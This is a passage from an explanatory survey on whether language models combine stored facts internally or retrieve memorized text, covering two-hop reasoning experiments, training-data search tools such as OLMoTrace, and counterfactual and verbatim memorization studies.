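The filter also removes harmless questions. A web page listing every country mentions them all together but teaches a model almost nothing about how any two are related. Removing questions only when the text shows a closer connection than a shared document would keep more of the harmless ones, but could also let in more shortcuts.

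The filter can also miss some shortcuts. The substitute collection isn't the model's training text, and a document may refer to a person by a nickname that the search doesn't cover. A model might also connect two names that never appear together, because it learned separate facts that brought their internal vectors closer. Passing the filter therefore makes a stored answer unlikely, but it doesn't prove that the model used the bridge entity.

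### Teaching a model invented facts

Inventing facts gives researchers complete control over what the model has been trained on. They usually teach the model these facts by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of text.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, researchers made up 693 chains of facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They put the two facts in separate training examples and phrased each one in 30 ways, so that the models would learn the fact and not just one wording of it. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-step question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with its answer. The researchers tested the models on the two-step questions for the other 243 chains.

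All four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, learned the individual facts and could combine them with good accuracy if they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers could also check the probability given to the correct city. It was about the same as for a city drawn at random from the other test answers, so these models didn't show even partial success.

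Storing the facts in the wrong layers does not seem to explain the models' low accuracy. A model has to use the marriage to identify Hay before it can look up Hay's birthplace, so the marriage must be stored in an earlier layer than the birthplace. Even if facts ended up in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should be around 50%. The researchers also forced the right order by training only the lower layers on marriages and only the middle layers on birthplaces, but accuracy stayed near chance.

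They then rewarded Llama for representing Hay at a middle layer while it processed the question about Russ's spouse. The model learned to do this for the chains it was trained on, but not for new ones.

Accuracy rose above chance when both facts in a chain always appeared in the same training document. The researchers count this as successful composition, but they point out that such a document makes Russ directly predictive of Showing. SOCRATES was meant to exclude this kind of subject-object association, so the result is better evidence that shared documents create shortcuts than that the model computed an intermediate step.

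The more convincing success came from combining an invented fact with a real one. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. No document could have connected this fictional person with Scala's creator. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and correctly answered roughly 20% of the two-step questions. It couldn't be expected to answer questions that relied on real facts it couldn't recall, so its success rate on the remaining questions was roughly a third.

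### Why invented facts are hard to combine

A model that fails to combine two invented facts may still compose facts learned in ordinary pretraining, because the training text covers the two kinds of fact very differently. Many pretraining documents are about Scala, and they mention it both as the answer to one question and as the subject of another. Hay appears in only two facts and at most one two-step question.

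The amount of practice may matter a great deal. In Zhang and colleagues' artificial data, 38,000 of the facts also appeared in 273,600 two-step training questions, or about seven for each fact. Their network learned to use some isolated facts as the first step of a question, but it never learned to use one as the second step.

This pattern fits the fine-tuning results. In the Nadia example, the first fact was invented, but the second, about Scala, was real. In the Russ and Hay example, both facts were new. Zhang and colleagues, who attribute the failure to the upper layers, also trained those layers to look up the missing facts from internal representations, without using any two-step questions. Accuracy improved substantially on the questions the model had previously failed.

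Fine-tuning may also store a fact in a form that the model can repeat but not easily use. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) edited facts in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, for instance by teaching a model that a person had become a citizen of Japan. The models recalled 97% to 100% of the new facts, but correctly answered only about 30% of questions such as who the head of state of that person's country is. Before the edits, they had correctly answered 51% to 55% of these questions using their original facts.

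To find out what had gone wrong, Shi looked at the model's internal state at the words that referred to the person's country. For 62% of the questions in one fine-tuned model, this state was still closer to the old country than to the new one in a layer where the second step reads it. The model could therefore answer "Japan" when asked about citizenship while the rest of its computation still used the old country.

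Shi then replaced that state with the one the original model has when it reads the word "Japan" in a neutral sentence. This raised Qwen2.5's accuracy to about 55%, up from 21% to 28% depending on how the fact had been taught. Inserting the state for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The model could still do the second step, but fine-tuning hadn't given it a usable state to start from.

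A training method based on this finding raised accuracy to 71% for Qwen2.5, compared with 54% for its original knowledge. Shi also reports an improvement on the invented-person questions from *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. But the model already knew the bridge entity in all of these tests, such as Japan or Scala. Hay has no established representation to copy, so the failure with two invented facts may have an additional cause.

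In Shi's work, 241 of the 300 two-step test cases used for one model had the edited fact as the last step. The correct answer to such a question is the word that fine-tuning has just taught the model to say, so the model may answer correctly without composing the two facts. Models given ordinary fine-tuning answered 81% to 89% of such questions correctly. A test of composition should use the new fact for the first step, so that the answer is never a word from the edit itself.

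### Storing each fact twice

Another way to study composition is to measure how much information a model has to store. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) compares three ways of answering questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?"

A model could separately memorize the answer to each two-step question, such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" It could instead store each relationship once and use the same lookup twice. But a transformer runs through its layers in order, so once it has identified Bob's mother, it can't go back to the earlier layers to look up her boss. It may therefore need a second copy of the facts in later layers.

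For $N$ people with $R$ relationships each, identifying one person takes $\log_2 N$ bits. The table gives the approximate storage needed for 10,000 people with 17 relationships each, excluding their names and other details. It assumes that a transformer can store about 2 bits per parameter, as earlier research found.

| Way of answering | Bits of storage | For this example | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
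| One copy of each fact, used twice | $NR\log_2 N$ | 2.3 million | 1.1 million |
| Two copies of each fact | $2NR\log_2 N$ | 4.5 million | 2.3 million |
| Every two-step answer stored separately | $NR^2\log_2 N$ | 38 million | 19 million |

Johnston and colleagues trained transformers with between 250,000 and 15 million parameters on up to 250,000 fictional people. When the models answered immediately, the amount they could learn at each size best matched what would be expected if they stored two copies of each fact. When they wrote the intermediate person's name first, it matched a single copy. This makes sense because writing the name lets the model run through all its layers again with that name as input.

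The fit was only approximate. On single facts, for example, the models stored about 1.6 bits per parameter instead of 2. But the account with two copies also correctly predicted which new questions a model could answer.

The researchers withheld different parts of the two-step questions from training while keeping every fact as a one-step question. Models could answer a new question if they had practised both of its halves in the right positions. Models that had never seen "mother" as the first step of a two-step question failed every question with that first step, although they had learned who everyone's mother was. Researchers reporting such a test therefore have to state which parts of the questions the model had practised and in which positions, as well as that the questions were new.

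This is stricter than what Zhang and colleagues found, since their network learned to use some isolated facts as a first step. That network was much larger relative to the number of facts, so it may have had more room to develop a general lookup. Neither study tested that explanation directly.

Some of the smallest models never learned to compose when Johnston and colleagues reduced the number of relationships from 17 to four and trained on ten two-step questions for every one-step question. Memorizing a two-step answer then lowered the total error 2.5 times as much as memorizing a single fact. The models filled their limited capacity with memorized two-step answers, never learned the single facts they would have needed to combine, and failed on every kind of new question.

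The researchers also trained simple classifiers to recover the bridge entity from the models' internal activity. The classifiers did no better on the models that composed than on those that had memorized the answers. The difference between the models therefore appeared in their answers to new questions but not in the decoding results, which is one reason to test behaviour even when a circuit looks clear.

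### When the facts are in the prompt

Researchers can also put invented facts in the prompt. The model can't have learned the answer during training, but the task is different because the model can copy information from the prompt instead of recalling it from its weights.

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, trained a three-layer transformer on prompts containing five chains of the form "A leads to B, B leads to C". Each prompt ended with the start of one chain, and the model had to give that chain's end. The researchers shuffled the labels for every prompt, so memorizing which labels belonged together did not help.

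Early in training, the model learned to recognize the five chain ends but picked one at random. After about 800 training steps, its accuracy rose abruptly towards 100%. The researchers traced the rise to a procedure that uses one layer for each stage. The first layer gives each item a copy of the item that leads to it. The second finds the item that follows A, which is B, and the third uses B to find C. With this procedure, each additional step in the chain requires another layer.

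The early stage shows how easily guessing can look like composition in a test. If the prompt had contained only one chain, a model that picked the end of a chain would always have been right. Llama 2 7B did well on English versions with a single chain, but adding one irrelevant chain halved the probability it gave to the correct answer. With more chains, it gave the correct ending about the same probability as each of the other endings. Fine-tuning on 1,000 prompts with one irrelevant chain fixed this, and the model then also handled prompts with four.

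Ordinary pretraining doesn't necessarily produce this ability early. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on prompts that contained the birth years of three people, three statements that another person was born in the same year as one of them, and a question about when one of these other people was born. No model reliably did better than guessing one of the three years, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens.

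Some larger models can reliably answer two-step questions. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) gave open models chains of facts with invented names, mixed with 16 irrelevant chains. Without writing out their reasoning, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models correctly answered every two-step question and at least 94% of three-step questions. This shows that they can compose facts given in a prompt, but it doesn't show whether they can compose facts they have to recall.

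### How recent models do

Models have improved considerably at combining facts from memory since SOCRATES. Greenblatt (2026) tested them on deliberately strange combinations in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*. One question was "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in (1900 + (atomic number of Rubidium))?" The model has to recall that rubidium has atomic number 37, then recall who won the prize in 1937, and answer without writing anything first.

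Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of the two-step questions and 18% of the three-step questions correctly. When Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, these scores rose to 60% and 34%. The added numbers give the model more positions at which to compute before it responds, though they contain no information about the answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7% with the same addition, while OpenAI's much older GPT-4 scored only 9.7% and 3.9%. All the models were at or near chance on four-step questions.

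Greenblatt didn't search any training text, so the case against retrieval depends on how the questions were designed. Few documents are likely to connect rubidium with a particular novelist, so a subject-object association is unlikely. To limit relation-object guessing, Greenblatt chose question types for which the most common answer is right less than 5% of the time. Greenblatt also avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president", which is so common that a model may treat it as another name for Andrew Johnson. Together, these precautions make it hard to explain a score of 46% without composition.

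The exact figures for Gemini are somewhat uncertain because users can't switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt started the model's answer for it and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong. The model might still have reasoned without the service showing it, but Greenblatt estimated a slightly under 10% chance that this had greatly inflated the scores. Limiting the length of the response made little difference.

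Many of these questions go through a number or a year, the kind of bridge entity on which models had scored about 5% in SOCRATES. The scores aren't directly comparable because the questions differ, but models no longer seem generally unable to use a year as an intermediate step. How familiar the facts are still matters. On a subset that Greenblatt considered better known, Claude Opus 4 scored 52%, compared with 31% overall, although Gemini 3 Pro scored 53%, compared with 60% overall.

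Accuracy falls from two steps to three by about as much as it would if each connection between facts failed independently. A two-step question has one connection and a three-step question has two. If each connection worked 60% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro would get $0.6^2 = 36\%$ of three-step questions right, close to its actual 34%. But the same calculation predicts about 22% for four-step questions, and the model scored near chance on those. It may run out of layers for looking up another fact.

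Detkov and colleagues found a similar decline in October 2026. They generated questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested each model only on questions for which it could recall every fact needed. Answering from memory without written reasoning, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models got 37% to 64% of two-step questions right, and at most 12% of those with four or more steps.

They guarded against shortcuts less thoroughly than SOCRATES did. They removed a question if Wikidata directly linked two entities that weren't neighbours in the chain, but they didn't check whether the entities appeared together in ordinary documents. A film and its director's birth year, for example, may have no direct link in Wikidata but appear together on thousands of web pages. Some of the correct two-step answers could therefore come from retrieval. To estimate how many, researchers would need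 to compare accuracy between pairs that often appear together and pairs that rarely do, while keeping the single facts equally familiar.

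## Searching the training text for the output

Researchers can search the training text of a few models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, publishes the data behind its OLMo models, and its tool OLMoTrace highlights the parts of an answer that appear word for word in that data. For OLMo 2 32B, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. The paper *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that a search takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens.

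### How OLMoTrace finds a match

Reading trillions of tokens for every query would take too long, so OLMoTrace uses an index built with infini-gram, a search engine for very large text collections. A suffix is everything from one position in a text to its end. Infini-gram sorts all the suffixes in the collection like entries in a dictionary, which puts every occurrence of a phrase in the same part of the list. Finding that part takes about 40 steps, because each step halves the remaining list.

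Suppose a model writes "Dallas is in Texas and its capital is Austin", and the training text consists of three invented documents:

- "Dallas is in Texas and so is Houston"
- "Texas and its capital city"
- "Its capital is Austin"

If we treat each word as one token, the sentence has nine starting positions, and OLMoTrace looks up the rest of the sentence from each one. One lookup finds the longest match even if the full phrase doesn't occur. For example, "Texas and its capital is Austin" doesn't occur, but it would fall between "Texas and its capital city" and "Texas and so is Houston" in the sorted list. Because the list is sorted, no other suffix can share more opening words with the phrase than the closer of these two neighbours does. The first shares four words and the second shares two, so the longest match is "Texas and its capital".

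| Starting word | Longest match | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Dallas is in Texas and | yes |
| is | is in Texas and | no |
| in | in Texas and | no |
| Texas | Texas and its capital | yes |
| and | and its capital | no |
| its | its capital | no |
| capital | capital is Austin | yes |
| is | is Austin | no |
| Austin | Austin | no |

The match from "its" stops after two words because the third document has "Its" with a capital letter. OLMoTrace then removes every span that lies inside a longer one, which leaves three. It does this by going through the spans from left to right and keeping only those that end later than every earlier span.

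To choose which of these to display, OLMoTrace multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each span and keeps the spans with the lowest products:

$$P(\text{span}) = \prod_i p(w_i).$$

Suppose that "is", "in" and "and" each make up one word in 100, "its" one in 1,000, "Texas" and "capital" each one in 10,000, and "Dallas" and "Austin" each one in 100,000. Multiplying the word frequencies in each span gives $10^{-15}$ for "Dallas is in Texas and", $10^{-13}$ for "Texas and its capital", and $10^{-11}$ for "capital is Austin". The number of spans OLMoTrace keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the output, rounded up, so here it keeps only the span with the lowest product. The user sees "Dallas is in Texas and" but not "capital is Austin", which contains the answer.

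Long spans tend to have a low product of token frequencies, but so do short spans of rare words. When Liu and colleagues ranked spans by this product, an AI judge rated the first document shown as relevant for 64% of answers, compared with 57% when they ranked spans by length alone.

Finally, OLMoTrace retrieves up to ten documents for each remaining span and orders them by how well they fit the prompt and the answer. These settings keep the display uncluttered, but someone testing for retrieval should save the full list of matches before the ranking step, which may well discard a short factual answer.

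### What to search for

OLMoTrace searches only for the model's answer. This works well for a long output such as a story or a proof, because it finds recited text regardless of the prompt. It doesn't help with the Dallas prompt, because the answer is a single word that appears in many documents. In that case, it is more useful to search for the prompt and answer together, to check whether the training text contained the completed sentence.

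To test for a direct association between Dallas and Austin, a researcher should search for co-occurrence instead. Infini-gram can also find places where several words appear within a set distance of each other, and a query can list alternatives for each word. *InfiniSearch* (Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers, 2026) uses such queries to allow for differences in wording. A query for the Dallas example might require "Dallas", "Austin" and either "capital" or "Capital" within ten tokens of each other.

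Some of the results will be harmless, so the count is most useful for comparing Dallas with other cities. This search is narrower than the SOCRATES filter, which counted any shared document.

The searcher also has to decide how long a match must be to count. If words were drawn independently, a span would appear about $N \times P(\text{span})$ times in a collection of $N$ tokens. With 4.6 trillion tokens and the invented frequencies above, the expected count is 0.005 for "Dallas is in Texas and" and 46 for "capital is Austin". Real documents would contain both phrases far more often, because people don't choose words independently when they write about cities. A low expected count therefore doesn't show that the model copied the span.

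Real text provides a better baseline. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) searched the training text for sentences that did not appear there in full. The partial matches averaged 6.5 to 8 tokens and the longest was 49, so they set the threshold for a long match at 50 tokens. That threshold suits claims about reciting a passage, but it would exclude short sentences such as "The capital of Texas is Austin".

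Finally, the search should cover every stage of training. OLMo 2 32B was trained on 4,575 billion tokens in pretraining, 34 billion in a second stage called mid-training, and 1.6 billion in post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and answer questions. The post-training data is easy to leave out because there is so little of it, but its examples look much more like the answers users get.

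In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) traced this model's answers to moral questions back to training documents. For English answers, 2.8% of the documents they found came from post-training, which supplies about 0.05% of all training documents. They caution that a larger share from the later stages may reflect how the model expresses its reasoning, not where it learned the content. It therefore helps to report matches from each stage separately.

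### What a match shows

Liu and colleagues give an example from mathematics. OLMo correctly solved a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, and its solution included the line

$$\binom{10}{4} = \frac{10!}{4!(10-4)!} = 210,$$

which counts the ways to choose four things from ten. OLMoTrace found this calculation word for word in the post-training data.

The model may have learned the whole line as a unit. But a model that applied the formula would probably write the same thing, because the notation is standard and there is only one correct result. How strongly a match supports retrieval depends on the ratio

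$$\frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{retrieval})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{composition})}.$$

For the binomial calculation, both probabilities are high and their ratio is close to 1, so the match is almost no evidence either way. The ratio is much higher for 50 tokens of unusual prose, although models occasionally complete a passage they never saw (see the next section).

The line also skips the most informative part of the calculation. Getting from the factorials to 210 means multiplying 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 to get 5,040, then dividing by 24. Without these steps, a reader can't tell whether the model did the arithmetic internally or recalled the result. A researcher could ask for the number of ways to choose five things from 37, which is 435,897, after checking that no training document gives that result. A correct answer would show that the model can do such calculations without a stored result,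 but a wrong answer would be harder to interpret because the arithmetic is also more difficult.

Even if the model did recall 210, it may not have retrieved the solution. The problem is to find the probability that someone has won a lottery's grand prize, given that they have won any prize. This is one probability divided by another, and both have 210 as their denominator, so it cancels out. The answer depends on other counts, which the model still had to work out or recall.

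Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as the cause of the output or as evidence that it is true. OLMoTrace doesn't examine the model, so it would find the same matching spans if a person had written the answer.

A match may not identify the right document. Barmina and colleagues gave models the first 50 tokens of training documents and let them continue. Between 9.0% and 13.6% of the continuations contained a long match, but only 1.0% to 2.2% reproduced the next 50 tokens of the same document. Most of the long matches came from other documents.

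### How often models reproduce training text

Barmina and colleagues also measured how often this happens when nobody is trying to extract training text. They wrote SimpleTrace, an open-source program that applies OLMoTrace's matching method to large batches of text. They tested OLMo 3 32B and two smaller models, Comma and DFM Decoder, whose training text is also public. The table shows the range across the models and collections.

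| What the model received | Outputs with a match of at least 50 tokens |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A new sentence similar to the training text | 1.4–2.8% |
| The opening of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

With no prompt, the models mostly reproduced text that exists in many copies, such as software licences and page templates. Of the 100 OLMo 3 matches the researchers inspected for this setting, 72 were coding exercises or other code.

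Given the low rates for sentences, models are unlikely to produce a typical answer by reciting a long passage. However, the sentences were controlled test inputs, not real user requests, and none of the models had gone through post-training. The rates also don't measure how often models retrieve short facts.

Farid and colleagues looked at which parts of an answer match the training text. They asked OLMo 2 32B for its reasoning, an explanation and a decision, and traced 26,382 English responses. Only about 3.1% of the generated tokens matched. Of those, 86% were in the reasoning, 12% in the explanation and about 1% in the decision. The researchers take this as evidence that the model does not reproduce memorized moral decisions.

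This evidence is weaker than it looks because a decision can be as short as a single digit, with few tokens to match, and the search favours long or unusual spans. A fairer comparison would divide the matched tokens in each part by that part's length. The search settings also limited how many spans could count, which may have lowered the overall figure. Right and wrong answers had almost the same overlap, which is more informative because it suggests that the model did not get more answers right by copying more text.

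### When a search finds nothing

A training document might say that Austin, the seat of the Texan government, is a few hours' drive from Dallas. The document could strengthen the model's association between the two cities without containing any sentence the model later writes. A search for the model's exact output would miss this document, so the lack of a match isn't evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step.

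Exact search has a similar problem with translation. Farid and colleagues also traced answers in five other languages, and most of the web pages they found were in the language of the answer (about 97% for English and 85% for Spanish). An exact search would find this even if the model had learned much of the content in another language, because a Russian page can't contain a long English sentence unless it quotes one.

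Renaming a variable in computer code is enough to break a match. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, tested this by taking fragments from known programs and replacing some of the repeated words with random strings. They then searched 100,000 programs for the original, using both OLMoTrace and their own method, which first finds programs with similar vector representations and then compares many small pieces of code. A method scores 100 if the right program always comes first in its results, and 50 if the right program always comes second.

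| Length of fragment | OLMoTrace | Their method |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| 15 tokens | 31.4 | 35.0 |
| 60 tokens | 44.3 | 89.6 |
| 480 tokens | 67.3 | 99.3 |

OLMoTrace became more accurate as the fragments got longer, but it fell far behind the other method. Short fragments often contain no renamed words and can match whole, while longer ones usually contain several, which split them into short pieces that many programs share. The other method's scores are the same as in a test where the researchers renamed words only half the time, so easier queries may explain part of the gap.

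More flexible searches find more, but they also produce more false matches. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds and allows for similar, added or missing words. The tool found test questions in training text that exact searches had missed. However, it measures similarity with word vectors, which give "gold medal" and "bronze medals" a fairly high score of 0.62. For a factual question, a single changed word can turn the right answer into a wrong one, so someone still has to read the results.

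Ruckdeschel and colleagues asked a language model to suggest related search terms. On a standard set of test queries, the original key terms matched 70% of the relevant documents, and the expanded set matched 85%. But the expanded set matched an average of 3.8 million documents per query, of which only about 228 were relevant.

Even a perfect search for paraphrases could not rule out geometric memory, which can produce answers that no document states.

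### Whose training text can be searched

Most downloadable models come without their training text. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) examined the documentation for 41 releases. All 14 in a more open group gave outsiders enough information to replicate the training data, but none of the 27 that offered mainly the weights did. Llama, Gemma and Qwen, which have public transcoders, were all in the less open group. A researcher who wants to trace a circuit and search the training text may therefore have to train a transcoder for a more open model first.

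A model can be open source even if some of its training text isn't available to search. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model that meets the Open Source Initiative's definition, although part of its training text is a commercially licensed collection. The definition allows developers to document data they can't share instead of releasing it.

By late 2026, researchers could choose from several fully open models. *Olmo 3* explains that Ai2 had connected its 2025 models to OLMoTrace. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) links to a list of all its training datasets, which anyone can download. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) comes with data mixtures, code and saved versions of the model from each major stage of training.

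On November 30, 2026, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presented five small models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 released them with their training data and 1,707 versions saved during training, so researchers can look for when a circuit appears. But 80% of the models' layers use a recurrent design instead of ordinary attention, so researchers may have to adapt methods developed for standard transformers.

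Being able to download the text doesn't make it searchable. In November 2026, Ruckdeschel and colleagues knew of only one public search service for a pretraining collection of this size, the one based on infini-gram. Barmina and colleagues built their own index for OLMo 3, which took 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time and 52 terabytes of storage.

Infini-gram's index is about six times the size of the text. The compressed version in *Infini-gram mini* (2025) is only 0.44 times the size of the text, but each search needs more computation. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) uses the search engine Elasticsearch, which can store a normalized version of the text alongside the exact one. This can help a search match "Its" with "its".

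For a closed model like Claude 3.5 Haiku, outsiders can only search a proxy corpus, a public collection that probably resembles the training text. SOCRATES relied on one, and *Infini-gram mini* covers several candidates, including three large collections of web pages from early 2025. A proxy is most reliable for text that exists in many copies. If it contains each training document with probability $r$, independently of the others, the chance that it includes at least one of $k$ documents with a given passage is

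$$1 - (1 - r)^k.$$

With $r = 0.3$, a passage that appears in one document would have a 30% chance of being in the proxy, and a passage that appears in ten would have a 97% chance. The second figure is correct only if the copies are independent, and real copies aren't, since a developer's filter may remove all of them at once. A proxy can still give a reasonable idea of whether documents mention Dallas and Austin together more often than some other pair.

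A proxy corpus can't show that the model trained on a particular page, or how often that page appeared in training. It also leaves out private data, including most of what companies use for post-training. OLMoTrace found the binomial calculation in post-training data. Researchers can estimate how much a proxy misses by searching both the proxy and an OLMo model's training text for the model's answers. The estimate would apply only roughly to a closed model, because its developer may have chosen and filtered the data quite differently.

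## Telling memorized text from text the model rebuilt

Researchers compare a model with one that did not train on a matching document to find out whether the first model needed that document to produce its output. These comparisons show that models can complete some passages that seem memorized by following a pattern or drawing on similar documents.

### Two definitions of memorization

The simplest definition of memorization depends only on the model's output. A text is extractable if the model, given $k$ tokens of it and always choosing the most probable next token, reproduces the following $k$ tokens exactly. Much of this research sets $k$ to 32 and uses the Pythia models, because their training text, the Pile, is public.

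Extractability is easy to test, but a text fails if the model gets even one token wrong. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, retested samples from a public list of texts extractable from Pythia. Of the sampled texts, 10% to 20% failed, probably because of small numerical differences between computers.

Passing the test doesn't show that the model needed to see the text. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) therefore compares models that trained on a text with models that did not. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) gives the formula as

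$$\operatorname{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\left[L(A(S), x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\left[L(A(S'), x)\right].$$

Here $S$ is a random selection of training documents that includes the text $x$, and $S'$ is one that leaves it out. $A(S)$ is the model trained on $S$, and $L$ is its accuracy on $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many selections and training runs.

A text can meet either definition without meeting the other. In this invented example, accuracy is the share of 32 tokens that a model predicts correctly when given all the tokens before each one.

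| Text | Correct tokens after training on it | Correct tokens without it | Counterfactual memorization | Extractable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A numbered list of chapters | 32 | 32 | 0 | yes |
| Minutes of a village meeting | 24 | 8 | 0.5 | no |

Any model that can count will complete the list, even if it hasn't memorized it. The meeting minutes fail the extractability test because the model gets eight tokens wrong, even though training on them tripled the number of tokens it gets right.

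Estimating the averages takes many models. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment that used 400. The texts with high counterfactual memorization were generally unconventional, such as tables, bullet lists, multilingual text and text in capital letters.

*TRAP* (2026) uses less compute by splitting the data in half and training one model on each half. Each model can then serve as the reference for texts that only the other one saw. The estimate is correct on average, but it is noisy for a single pair of models because it depends on the particular split and on randomness in training.

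Counterfactual memorization also differs from retrieval. If only one training document places a tiny town in Texas, a model trained without that document might fail to name the capital of the town's state, even if it normally composes such answers, because it wouldn't know which state the town is in. Leaving out a sentence that answers the Dallas question might change nothing, because thousands of other documents connect Dallas with Austin. The measure is most useful for long passages, where a single missing fact can't easily explain a large loss of accuracy.

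### Adding a text to the training data

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, made the comparison without training models from scratch. They took a version of Pythia saved partway through training and continued training two copies of it on the same data, except that they inserted new passages into the data for one copy. The passages came from sources published after the Pile's cutoff date, and none shared more than 50 consecutive characters with the Pile.

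In one experiment, the researchers inserted each passage only once. Afterwards, a model with 6.9 billion parameters could reproduce at most about 12 tokens in a row on average, or about five if the passage's tokens were in random order. Each training step used 128 examples, whereas Pythia's original training used 1,024, which would have diluted the effect of a single passage further.

Yet the finished Pythia model seemed to have memorized some very rare passages. In a sample of memorized texts, 6% appeared less than once in every five million training examples. Huang and colleagues read these texts and found four explanations.

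| Explanation | Share of the rare texts |
|---|---|
| Standard wording, with the variable parts usually given in the prompt | 54% |
| Other versions of the text with different spacing, punctuation or wording | 21% |
| A pattern that continues, such as a numbered list | 17% |
| Common phrases combined according to a rule that the prompt makes clear | 8% |

Stanford AI Lab describes an example of the last kind. A medical text spells out the enzyme abbreviations AST and ALT and gives an older abbreviation for each. The passage occurs only once in the Pile. Pythia 6.9B completes it word for word, but so does a version of the model saved before training reached the passage. That version had presumably learned the names from other medical texts, and the prompt showed how to arrange them.

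An earlier version of the model is a convenient control, but the result is clear only when it succeeds. If it fails, the cause could be the missing passage or less training on everything else. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both copies the same amount of training.

Even a memorized passage can contain words the model would have predicted without training on it. In the experiments with a 160-million-parameter model, the copy trained without the passages correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the other copy had memorized.

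### Removing a text from the training data

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained four models, with between about 300 million and 2.8 billion parameters, on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. (This is a different group from the one behind OLMoTrace.) Liu and colleagues gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it reproduced the next 25. The smallest model did so for 76,648 sequences and the largest for 175,813.

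The researchers deleted these sequences from the training data and trained new models from scratch. When they deleted only exact copies, the new models still completed up to 40% of the sequences. When they also deleted any stretch of 50 tokens that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, the new models completed about 1%. These shares were fairly stable across model sizes. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the exact-copy test on OLMo 2 1B, as one of many experiments in a single training run.

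Most of the 40% therefore seems to come from close copies that the first filter missed. Liu and colleagues found a nearly identical text in the original training data for every remaining sequence they looked up. The few sequences that survived the stricter filter were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case of a model independently inventing the deleted text in a way they would call creative.

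Deleting exact copies from the training data can thus make a memorized text look like one the model worked out. A stricter filter can cause the opposite error. The phrase "the capital of the state" appears both in the question about Dallas and in sentences such as "Austin is the capital of the state of Texas". Filtering out every passage that shares a five-word phrase with the question would remove statements of a fact the model needs to compose the answer. If the retrained model then failed, this would not show that the original had retrieved the answer.

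Liu and colleagues also showed that a model can memorize a text from damaged copies. They took three recent texts of about 250 tokens each and made up to 2,000 altered versions of each. One method replaced about half the tokens with random ones, at different positions in each version. After fine-tuning on these versions, even a Qwen2.5 model with 500 million parameters completed the original word for word. The test was artificial, but web pages also contain excerpts and faulty transcriptions of the same text. A model could piece together a passage from such copies that an exact search of the training data would not find.

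### Recited, rebuilt or guessed

Retraining is too expensive for most models, so researchers have also tried to classify extractable texts without it. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, divided the texts extractable from Pythia models into three groups:

- Recitation covers texts with at least six copies in the training data, such as software licences and Bible quotations.
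- Reconstruction covers texts that repeat a phrase or continue a sequence of numbers.
- Recollection covers the rest, which are rare and do not follow either pattern.

Recitation accounted for most of the texts in every model. Recollection's share grew from 4.49% in the smallest model (70 million parameters) to 11.34% in the largest (12 billion). Larger models therefore seem better at reproducing rare texts that they could not continue by counting or repeating.

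However, these groups depend on the text and the number of copies, not on what the model does. A numbered list that appears in ten documents counts as recitation, although the model may continue it by counting. Recollection includes many legal and religious texts, which Prashanth and colleagues suspect differ only slightly from other versions in the training data, for example in translation or numbering.

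In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2026) tested whether the groups correspond to different mechanisms. They recorded which tokens the model attended to in each text and trained image classifiers to predict each text's group from these attention maps. If two groups involve different attention mechanisms, a classifier should be able to tell them apart.

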